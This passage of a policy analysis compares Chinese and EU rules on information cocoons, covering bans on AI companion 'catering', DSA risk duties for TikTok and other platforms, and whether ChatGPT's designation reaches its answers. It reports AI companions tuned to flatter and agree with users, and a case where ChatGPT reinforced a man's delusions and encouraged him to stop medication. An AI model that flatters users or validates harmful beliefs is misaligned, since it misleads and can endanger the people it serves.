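Several Chinese commentators describe catering in terms that would fit an information cocoon. 董 (2026) writes in the *Zhejiang Daily* article *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* that an AI that tells people only what they want to hear becomes a wall that blocks out the real world. Dong and Wang call catering a design choice that companies make to keep users talking, by tuning their systems to favour content that fits what users already think and like. Interviewed in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan warns of a closed loop of "emotional solipsism", in which real relationships no longer correct or balance what a person feels.

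On this view, the ban addresses the right cause. If Lin's companion stops agreeing with him automatically, he is more likely to hear that electric taxis cost less to run. The ban also covers agreement itself, which the duties on feeds do not. If inspectors focus on the goals companies set, as Article 10 allows, they could discourage flattery without deciding which opinions a companion should mention.

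However, the clause protects people's relationships, and a person can have good relationships while hearing only one side of every question. Lin may see his brother every Sunday and agree with him about petrol cars. A companion could encourage those visits, remind Lin that it is a machine, never compliment him, and still give him five arguments against the ban and none for it. This gap is serious because, in the experiments on attitude extremity, one-sided facts affected people's attitudes more than validation did.

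Xin's five principles for governing companions are transparency, doing good and avoiding harm, privacy, safety and accountability. None of them requires a range of views. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. Xin concludes that the American laws let adults choose their own relationships with AI and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while China's approach tries to protect a person's place in real society. China's aim is much wider, but it still concerns people's ties to one another.

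The critics have the stronger argument about breadth. The ban could reduce one cause of cocoons inside companion apps, and it would do more if regulators adopted the reading with "or", but it doesn't require a companion to tell users anything new.

Even that limited benefit depends on someone deciding how much catering is too much. Zhang Linghan considers the lack of measurable thresholds the hardest part of the Measures, both for inducing addiction and for deciding when a person must step in. A tester could give a companion 1,000 pairs of conversations in which the user takes opposite sides of the same dispute. If the companion agreed with the user both times in 400 pairs, it would be following the user rather than holding a consistent position. But the Measures don't specify whether 400 is excessive, and a friend who listens sympathetically might score badly too. Fan Kefeng of the China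 Electronics Standardization Institute, quoted by Economic Information Daily, wants more detailed supervision and supporting standards, which could set such a limit.

The Measures are also weak on who is responsible. Many companion apps run on another company's language model, and part of a model's tendency to agree with users comes from its training. Dong and Wang complain that the Measures don't distinguish the model's supplier from the company that offers the companion. The draft defined a provider as an organisation or person that uses AI to offer a human-like service, but the agencies dropped the definition. Dong and Wang would hold the app's operator mainly responsible, and the supplier only if it knew or should have known about a dangerous use. This division is fair when an operator designed a character to be clingy. It works less well for sycophancy, because an operator can discourage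 it with instructions but can't easily train it out of another company's model.

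## The EU's systemic-risk duties for large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest companies to assess and reduce the harm their services might do to society. European law does not ban information cocoons, and a narrow feed matters under the DSA only if it contributes to one of the harms the law lists.

### What counts as a systemic risk

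The heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 per cent of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must designate each service, and the duties begin four months after it notifies the company. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X have all been designated.

Article 34, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires these companies to assess their systemic risks every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The article lists four kinds of risk:

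- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and the freedom and pluralism of the media
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

The DSA doesn't say exactly when a risk becomes systemic. Companies must weigh severity and probability, and recital 79 (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) suggests they consider how many people a harm affects and how hard it would be to undo. They must also consider how their recommender systems influence each risk. Under recital 84, they should look at lawful content as well as illegal content, which matters here because nearly everything in an information cocoon is lawful.

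Suppose the basketball fan moves to Lisbon, opens TikTok and gets eight basketball clips out of ten. If he stops after ten minutes, his well-being is fine. Someone could argue that millions of feeds like his leave citizens ignorant of local politics, which damages civic discourse and perhaps media pluralism. That argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence of an effect on public life, because viewers like him may still hear the news on the radio.

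Once a company has identified a risk, Article 35 requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it. The article's eleven examples include redesigning the service and adapting the recommender system. They don't include adding variety, though a company could choose to do that. Recital 88 mentions improving the visibility of "authoritative information sources". This sounds a little like the Chinese duty to display mainstream values, but it is optional, and the recital doesn't tie authority to any official set of values.

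The other relevant articles don't require varied content either.

| Article | What the company must do | Bearing on a narrow feed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of its recommender system, and make any choice between versions easy to reach | Users can learn why the feed is narrow |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | An auditor checks the risk assessment and the measures |
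| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Users have a way out |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Outsiders could measure the narrowing |
| 42 | Publish the risk and audit reports | The public can read what the company admits |

The explanation under Article 27 can be quite general. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that a platform need not disclose every parameter or how it weights them. TikTok could say that viewing time matters without saying whether it counts twice or twenty times as much as a "like".

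In Article 38, profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their interests. As with the Chinese off switch, the company decides what replaces the personalised feed and can leave personalisation on by default. The Council's text of the article mentions only platforms, but the version Prighter reproduces also includes very large search engines, as does recital 94.

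Under Article 40, researchers can apply through a national regulator for a platform's internal data if they are independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. The Chinese rules on feeds have no equivalent. Researchers may use the data to study systemic risks and whether a company's remedies work. A team could therefore ask for logs of what TikTok showed people before and after they pressed "not interested". The company can ask the regulator to amend the request if it would expose trade secrets or weaken security. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers enough access even to public data, ASIL reports.

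### TikTok's report on "Concentrated Content"

TikTok has to describe publicly how its feed narrows. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how the company's 2025 risk report treats "Concentrated Content", TikTok's term for repeated videos on one theme. In the report, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on people's interests and past engagement may narrow what they see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even if every video complies with TikTok's rules.

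TikTok then groups this risk with extended use, comparing oneself with others and, for minors, dangerous challenges, in a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks". It rates the category only as a whole. Severity is medium-high and harm is "likely", which makes the risk medium-high before any remedy and medium afterwards. A reader can't tell how much of the rating comes from narrowing, and the rating could fall if TikTok removed more videos of dangerous challenges and changed nothing else.

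TikTok's main remedy is "dispersion", which stops the system from recommending a run of similar videos on themes that may become a problem when repeated. This is close to *dasan*, the scattering that Chinese regulators encourage. ByteDance owns both TikTok and Douyin. But TikTok disperses only certain themes, so the man in Lisbon would probably still get his eight basketball clips. TikTok says it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information", but it doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates.

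Isola's most damaging criticism is that TikTok's evidence doesn't show whether dispersion works. TikTok supports its medium rating with figures on the videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so the removal figures can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video in a row about dieting. TikTok also reports how many people adopt its user tools, but that number doesn't measure the tools' effect on their feeds.

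TikTok may well have better evidence than the published report contains. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review that described a control group of about 10 per cent of users. TikTok withheld from this group design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One member was Chase Nasca, who killed himself in February 2022, aged 16, after TikTok had shown him video after video about sadness and suicide. If TikTok assigned people to the group at random, comparing them with other users could show what the changes achieved. The published report needed this kind of evidence, though TikTok obtained it by leaving teenagers without a safety feature.

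*Measuring Risk*, a study from KGI, a Georgetown University institute, found a similar gap at both Meta and TikTok. Internal documents from American lawsuits differed significantly from the companies' EU reports on how well their safeguards worked. The EU reports mostly described policies, tools and user controls, and contained very little about whether any of them reduced harm.

Auditors are supposed to catch this, but their opinions are hard to interpret. The accounting firm KPMG counted 19 platforms with negative overall opinions. Only Snapchat and the pornography site Stripchat received better ones, so TikTok was evidently among the 19. Yet KPMG (2026) also found that 79 per cent of the second-year opinions on individual duties were positive, 15 per cent were positive with comments, and 6 per cent were negative. One or two failures are apparently enough to make the overall opinion negative,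 so TikTok's result is little evidence about Concentrated Content.

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists its auditor's recommendations on how the company explains its recommenders and assesses its systemic risks. Under Article 37, auditors make recommendations when their opinion isn't fully positive, so the auditor found shortcomings in both. But the law sets no minimum level of variety for auditors to test against, so they can mainly check whether the company investigated the risk properly and chose sensible measures.

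### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's findings on recommender design are all preliminary. They set out what the Commission believes a company did wrong, and the company can inspect the evidence and reply before any final decision.

| Company | Step | Does it concern narrowing? |
|---|---|---|
| X | Fine of €120 million for transparency breaches, December 2025 | No |
| TikTok | Preliminary finding on addictive design, February 2026 | Partly, because it includes personalised recommendations |
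| Meta | Irish investigations into access to non-profiled feeds, opened May 2026 | Only by helping users to leave |
| Meta | Preliminary finding on addictive design, July 2026 | Partly, for the same reason |
| Meta | Investigation of "rabbit holes", still open in July 2026 | Yes |
| TikTok | Preliminary finding on "rabbit holes", November 2026 | Yes, for potentially harmful subjects |

X's fine was the first under the DSA, according to the Computer Weekly article *European Commission*. In January 2026 the Commission widened an investigation of X to cover the risks from its recommender system. The Commission is also examining TikTok's recommender system in connection with Romania's annulled presidential election, according to the EFF, an American digital rights group. The TikTok case concerns people manipulating the system to promote a candidate, which could happen even in a very varied feed.

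The two findings on addictive design concern infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications as well as recommendations. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission's proposed remedies included disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective breaks at night (Lexology Pro, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). Both could shorten sessions without changing the mix of videos. The Commission also wants TikTok to adapt its recommender system, which might change the mix.

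In July the Commission made similar charges against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). Its separate inquiry into Meta's rabbit holes was still under way that month, according to Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*.

The 6 November 2026 finding against TikTok comes closest to a case about cocoons. The Commission says a rabbit hole forms when someone interacts with one type of video and the feed supplies more and more of it. Officials told Martin they had analysed around 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" clips and the dieting trend SkinnyTok. They said such videos can look harmless one at a time, but hundreds or thousands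 of them can damage mental well-being.

The Commission also tested TikTok's remedies and concluded that dispersion is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and "not interested" stops working after a while. Wang and Zhang had described the same short-lived effect in Chinese apps, comparing it to a day trip outside the cocoon, but gave no measurements. The Commission says it has measurements and is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. Outsiders therefore can't yet check the result, though TikTok can challenge the evidence.

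Officials said this was, to their knowledge, the first enforcement action of its kind in the world. China had told its platforms two years earlier to stop promoting homogeneous, addictive content, so the claim is true only if it means a formal case against one named company.

A rabbit hole is also a narrower idea than a cocoon. Suppose Marta, also in Lisbon, gets eight dieting clips, one cooking clip and one news item. Her feed has the same entropy as the basketball fan's, 0.92 bits, but the Commission's case covers her because the eight clips are about dieting.

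More variety wouldn't necessarily help her. If TikTok showed her equal numbers of clips about dieting, loneliness and sadness, the entropy would rise to 1.58 bits, and she might well feel worse. A good test of the remedy would count the potentially harmful clips she sees and measure how close together they appear. It would barely need to measure how varied the rest of her feed is.

The Commission's proposed remedy could strengthen some cocoons. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what people explicitly say they want, instead of signals such as viewing time. This could help Marta, who might linger on dieting clips but would ask for cooking if the app gave her the choice. But the basketball fan would ask for basketball, and Sunstein's original worry was about feeds that people choose for themselves.

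The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired that provision.

### The Dutch case on non-profiled feeds

In October 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom won interim proceedings against Meta in an Amsterdam court. Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling, but the option was hard to find, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when users reopened them. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach for Dutch users and to remember their choice, or pay a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

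The ruling was about users' freedom to choose a feed, and the judge didn't have to decide whether Meta's usual feed was too narrow. But it addressed a problem that also concerned Chinese regulators, whose 2024 checklist told companies not to keep asking users to turn recommendations back on. A setting that resets itself is more effective than any pop-up at returning users to the recommended feed.

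Other authorities and campaigners have since taken up the same issue. On 5 May 2026 the Irish regulator opened two investigations into whether Facebook and Instagram use manipulative designs that may keep people from choosing a non-profiled feed (Coimisiún na Meán, *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). The campaign group EDRi (2026) made a similar complaint about YouTube in March. If these efforts succeed, more people will be able to leave a personalised feed, but the DSA doesn't require the alternative to be more varied.

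### The EU and China compared

For feeds, the two systems differ on nearly every practical point.

| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Designated services with 45 million monthly EU users, for the risk duties | Any company using recommendation algorithms to supply online information in mainland China |
| What triggers the duty | Designation, and then a risk that the company or the Commission identifies | Use of an algorithm; for cocoons, mainly a campaign notice |
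| Who defines the harm | The law in broad terms, then the company, the Commission and the courts | The CAC and its partner agencies |
| Who checks | The company, a paid auditor, regulators and approved researchers | The company, local cyberspace offices and the CAC |
| What outsiders can see | Risk and audit reports without confidential parts, main parameters, some data | User controls, filing numbers, short explanations of algorithms, official summaries |
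| Sanctions | Up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties | No fine for narrowness alone; fines or suspension for related breaches |

The EU's size threshold leaves a large gap in coverage. A Portuguese app with two million users could show each user a single subject all day without having to assess the risks. It would still have to explain the main parameters of its recommender system, unless it was a very small company. A Chinese app of the same size would have to follow the 2022 Provisions, and regulators could also target it in an enforcement campaign.

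For a company planning its feed, the most important difference is who defines the harm. Chinese officials treat a cocoon as a problem in itself, so the basketball fan's feed concerns them even if he is happy and well informed. The Commission has to link a narrowed feed to damage to something on the DSA's list. This requirement protects harmless enthusiasms, but it also makes a case over a slow loss of shared knowledge unlikely, because such a loss is difficult to prove.

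European law allows much larger fines than China's 2022 Provisions, which set a maximum of 100,000 yuan. Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance hoped for revenue of as much as $186 billion in 2025. The maximum European fine, 6 per cent of annual turnover, would then be about $11 billion. If ByteDance ignored an order to comply, Article 76 allows further penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about $25 million a day. Chinese data law also allows far larger fines than the 2022 Provisions, but they don't apply to a feed merely because its content is narrow.

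A large maximum fine may have little effect during a long case. The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency*. It published the preliminary finding on rabbit holes 991 days later, whereas the Chinese campaign of 2024–2025 lasted 82 days. Some of the European delay allowed for better evidence and a fair hearing, but a 13-year-old who joined TikTok when the proceedings began was at least 15 by the finding, and TikTok didn't have to change its feed in the meantime.

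### What critics say about each model

Lawyers for companies object that the DSA's idea of risk is too vague. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the DSA neither defines nor expressly prohibits "addictive design", which the Commission nevertheless treats as a systemic risk. In a client briefing, the firm asks what the Commission must prove before it forces a platform to redesign itself, and whether it may legitimately do so when the first effect could be to destroy the platform's value to creators and advertisers. A company worried about rabbit holes has a similar complaint, because the DSA sets no limit on how many similar videos a platform may recommend.

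Leaving the number out is reasonable because a fixed limit would suit some subjects badly, and companies could get round it by relabelling their topics. Companies have the data, so it makes sense for them to choose and defend their own limits. But this works only if a company states its limit and shows what it achieves, and TikTok's report did neither.

Civil society groups make nearly the opposite complaint, that companies are allowed to do too little. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress in how platforms deal with civic discourse and elections between the first and second rounds of risk reports. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, should examine companies' assessments critically and make more use of outside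 research. These criticisms matter for information cocoons because civic discourse and media pluralism are the parts of the DSA that could cover missing viewpoints, although none of the steps in the enforcement table uses them that way.

The main objection to the Chinese model is that officials control content. The regulator that tells platforms to make feeds more varied also enforces the rules on mainstream values and unapproved news, so a platform is safer adding official material than a critical view of government policy. Chinese officials would reply that they can act for the public before a harm has grown large enough to prove in court.

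In their TikTok case, European Commission officials and their psychologists had to decide which lawful subjects become harmful when repeated, although European regulators claim to avoid such judgements. The officials stressed that the case wasn't about removing videos, and the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains that the law does not regulate content directly. Someone who finds comfort in videos about loneliness might resent the officials' decision. TikTok can at least contest it, since the Commission must disclose its objections and allow a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel any fine.

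## Whether the EU duties reach ChatGPT

The DSA's systemic-risk duties will apply to ChatGPT by January 2027, but it is still unclear whether they cover everything the assistant does. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), making it the first generative AI service in the law's strictest tier (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). But ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and those answers can be just as one-sided as those based on a search.

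### The user figures

ChatGPT search had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, more than four times the threshold of 45 million. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives earlier figures of 11.2 million for October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. The number rose to 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. The designation was based on a later figure of 159.1 million. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) compares this with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing, the only two search engines designated before ChatGPT.

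Companies supply these numbers themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the method. This hardly matters here, because ChatGPT search would still be above the threshold, with over 46 million users, even if OpenAI's latest count were four times too high. The count includes only people who use the search features, so the assistant as a whole probably has more.

### Why a written answer is hard to classify

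The DSA regulates intermediaries, which carry, store or find information that mostly comes from other people. If Marta, the TikTok user in Lisbon, asks ChatGPT whether her city should ban petrol cars, the model writes the answer itself. ChatGPT therefore doesn't fit easily into any of the three categories that might apply.

| Category | What the DSA's definition requires | Does the answer to Marta fit? |
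|---|---|---|
| Hosting service, Article 3(g)(iii) | Storing information that a user provided, at the user's request | Badly: Marta provided only the question |
| Online platform, Article 3(i) | Hosting that also spreads the user's information to the public | No: only Marta sees the answer |
| Online search engine, Article 3(j) | Letting users search, in principle, all websites, and returning results in any format | Yes if ChatGPT searched the web, doubtful if it didn't |

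Philipp Hacker and two other legal scholars argued in 2023 that generative models fall outside the hosting category because the model, not the user, produces the text. They also relied on the 2011 judgment in L'Oréal v eBay, in which the EU's Court of Justice found that a host can lose that status by ceasing to be neutral, for example by promoting users' content. A company whose software writes the content is even less neutral than such a host.

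Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept this about the model's answers but point out that ChatGPT also stores users' questions. Marta expects to find her conversation again tomorrow, so she is implicitly asking OpenAI to keep it. This is a fair argument for calling ChatGPT a host, but it does little about narrowing, because the model's answer, rather than the stored question, is what leaves arguments out.

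An online platform must make a user's information available to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*. Marta can share her conversation through a link, but ChatGPT has no public feed where strangers would see it. Custom GPTs fit the definition better. These are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and can publish for others to find. If a drivers' association published one that argued against car bans, it would be quite like a post on a platform.

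Lorente and Gardhouse found no figures for how many people use custom GPTs, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether custom GPTs meet the threshold. OpenAI might also claim an exception, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, for minor, purely ancillary features that people can't use without the main service.

The search engine definition fits ChatGPT well when it searches the web for Marta, because a few paragraphs of prose are one possible "format" for results. Recital 119 of the EU's AI Act supports this reading, since it describes providing a search engine through a chatbot that searches websites and combines what it finds into a single output.

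The definition fits less well when ChatGPT relies only on what it learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the model still stores and retrieves knowledge much as an index does, and that it meets the same need. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) also favours looking at what a service does for its users, and cites the Commission's decision against X, which took a "functional approach" to another DSA term. But a printed encyclopedia also answers questions on almost any subject, and its readers are not searching websites. The functional argument is much stronger for answers that draw on a web search.

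A search engine must also be an intermediary service. The DSA divides intermediaries into services that transmit, cache or host information, but doesn't assign search engines to any of the three. Lorente and Gardhouse would classify search engines as hosting services because they store people's queries. The omission affects Google Search as much as ChatGPT, so OpenAI could hardly rely on it alone to escape the law.

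### What the Commission, OpenAI and scholars say

The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts "including by searching the web", according to the Commission's full press release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had hoped to finish the procedure by the end of March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026), but it took five months longer. Before the decision, a Commission spokesman told reporters that language models could fall under the DSA "on a case-by-case basis", as GDN Online reported. The decision on ChatGPT therefore doesn't necessarily settle the status of other assistants.

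OpenAI's description of its services would support a narrow designation. Its user figures are for "ChatGPT search", and its 2024 report under the DSA lists ChatGPT and ChatGPT Search separately, describing the second as a tool within the first. But in its transparency reports, OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties on search engines since 2024 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). A company can challenge its designation in court, but Amazon lost such a case in November 2025 (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23*, 2025).

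Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had been arguing since 2023 that ChatGPT could be designated, say the decision doesn't appear to separate the assistant's functions. They compare it with the decision on Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. That example seems to count against their reading, because it shows the Commission dividing an app into parts. The Commission did the same in January 2026 with WhatsApp, which it designated because of the 51.7 million people who use its public Channels.

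Their other argument is more persuasive. Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one of those systems. The Commission's press release also mentions powers to investigate "any related system". The argument is strongest for the language model itself, if the same model writes Marta's answer with or without a search.

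### If only the search function counts

A narrow reading would split Marta's use of ChatGPT in ways she wouldn't notice.

| What ChatGPT does for Marta | Duties limited to search | Duties on the whole assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the city's plan and links to news reports | Apply | Apply |
| Argues for or against a ban from its training alone | Apply only if the model is a related system | Apply |
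| Uses a saved note that she hates traffic fumes | Apply when the note affects a search or the answer based on it | Apply |
| Takes her side in a quarrel with her sister | Probably don't apply | Apply |

Under the narrow reading, the risk duties would cover an answer only if ChatGPT ran a search to produce it, and the software determines automatically when to search. If Marta asked the same question twice, the duties could cover only one of the answers. OpenAI could also reduce the number of regulated answers by making ChatGPT search less often, although its answers on current events would get worse.

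Lorente and Gardhouse report that ChatGPT searches for 46 per cent of queries, which would leave more than half outside any duties that cover only search. They use this figure to argue that every ChatGPT user should count towards the threshold, but it is doubtful because they cite a Forbes article about company culture for it. Now that 185.6 million people use ChatGPT's search, which answers OpenAI has to examine matters more than which users count.

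### What a risk assessment could test

As with feeds, OpenAI only has to assess whether narrow answers contribute to a harm on the DSA's list, and they plausibly could. If ChatGPT gave supporters and opponents of a car ban different facts before a local vote, that might damage civic discourse. Constant agreement could also harm vulnerable people. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a New York Times investigation into a case in which ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication.

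Media pluralism, which Article 34(1)(b) names, may be the most promising ground. It could apply even when everyone gets the same answer, which is not a cocoon in Sunstein's sense. If ChatGPT cited the same three newspapers to every user in Portugal, those users would share a set of facts, but other newspapers would lose readers and perhaps close. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore think the assessment should examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility.

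The evidence on traffic to publishers is mixed. Verfassungsblog cites research by the company TollBit that found people click through from chatbots 95.7 per cent less often than from traditional search. The blog got this finding from a publishers' trade group, which has an interest in the result. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT sent users to news sites 25 million times between January and May 2025, up from 1 million the year before. Both can be true if people asked chatbots far more questions. Neither figure measures how the clicks were divided among publishers, which is what matters for pluralism.

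OpenAI could measure that division from its own logs. If ChatGPT's links on Portuguese politics went equally to five outlets, their entropy would be log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If one outlet got 80 per cent and the other four got 5 per cent each, the entropy would be 1.12 bits. Such a fall would be a warning sign of reduced pluralism.

Testing for viewpoints would take more work. OpenAI could put 1,000 questions about disputed proposals to two test accounts, one whose saved notes suggest the user supports each proposal and one whose notes suggest the user opposes it. It would count the arguments on each side and compare the sources, then repeat the test with memory off and again with search off. If the two accounts' answers differed as much without search as with it, an assessment limited to search would miss a large part of the problem. OpenAI would have to decide how much difference is acceptable,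 as TikTok does with repeated videos.

Lorente and Gardhouse also worry that one fluent answer discourages people from comparing sources, which could slowly weaken democratic debate. This would be much harder to test, because the harm would build up over years and people have many other reasons to stop comparing sources. The experiment that found people learned about as much from a chatbot as from searching the internet is somewhat reassuring, but it measured what people knew, not whether they kept comparing sources.

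Outside researchers will be able to test some of this. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research group, is already using the DSA's data access rules to study whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect similar studies of ChatGPT. The rules also give researchers without special approval a right to publicly accessible data. This right is less useful for studying an assistant than a social network, because most conversations with an assistant are private. Researchers would need test accounts, or logs that OpenAI had anonymized.

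### What the AI Act adds

The ban on manipulation in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies whether or not ChatGPT is a search engine. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The ban applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

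ChatGPT's answer to Marta would probably pass at every step. It may give her five arguments for a car ban and three against, but a lopsided list is hardly a manipulative technique. She may not decide anything after reading it, and if she signs a petition, nobody has suffered significant harm. The case against OpenAI would be stronger if ChatGPT's sycophancy pushed someone to give up necessary medication. OpenAI could still reply, as a Chinese company might under Article 8 of the 2022 Provisions, that it never set out to build a system that does this.

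The second provision is in the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published in July 2025 and OpenAI signed. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet the Act's duties. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and "harmful manipulation". The last is the risk that a model could help someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, for example through deception or personalised persuasion.

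A developer assessing this risk would naturally test how well the model changes people's minds. A model that always agrees with Marta might score low because it doesn't change her view, and that score would make it look safe. The experiments on attitude extremity suggest that it could still make her more certain, which a test that only counts people who switch sides would miss.

Neither provision requires diversity. An assistant can present both sides and still manipulate someone, for instance by inventing a frightening statistic for one side. A company could also remove all manipulation from its assistant and still have one that leaves out half the arguments.

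The two EU laws also use "systemic risk" differently. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the AI Act defines the term, whereas the DSA lists examples and uses a service's reach to decide which companies have duties. The AI Act's definition concerns the capabilities of the most advanced models. Narrow answers don't require an advanced model, so the DSA fits this risk better. The AI Act also relies on the DSA when a model is part of a designated search engine. Recital 118 presumes that the company meets the corresponding AI Act duties by managing risks under the DSA, unless significant risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover.

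### The Chinese and European routes

China's rules cover assistants through a broad definition of algorithms, while the EU's rules cover them based on the type and size of the service.

| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| What brings an assistant in | Using a generative algorithm to provide information to users in mainland China | Qualifying as a search engine or platform and having 45 million monthly EU users |
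| A web-searching assistant with 2 million users | In scope | General duties only, without the risk assessment |
| A very popular assistant that never searches the web | Very likely in scope | Doubtful, unless it qualifies as a platform |
| The company's role in the answers | Producer of the content | Intermediary |
| Duty on one-sided answers | None that is specific | Assess and reduce them if they contribute to a listed harm |

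The Chinese definition is harder to avoid because it covers generative algorithms, and an assistant can't work without generating text. Doubao would still use a generative algorithm without its search function, whereas OpenAI would have a serious argument for ending ChatGPT's designation if it removed web search. But the EU has already issued a formal decision about a named assistant.

The two systems also assign responsibility for the text differently. The 2023 Measures hold a Chinese company responsible as the producer of what its assistant writes, which encourages it to leave out anything risky. The DSA treats OpenAI as an intermediary, which can escape liability for content that other people supply. Lorente and Gardhouse question whether that protection makes sense for a system that produces its own answers. If a court denied OpenAI that protection, the company would have a similar reason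 to make ChatGPT more cautious about disputed subjects.
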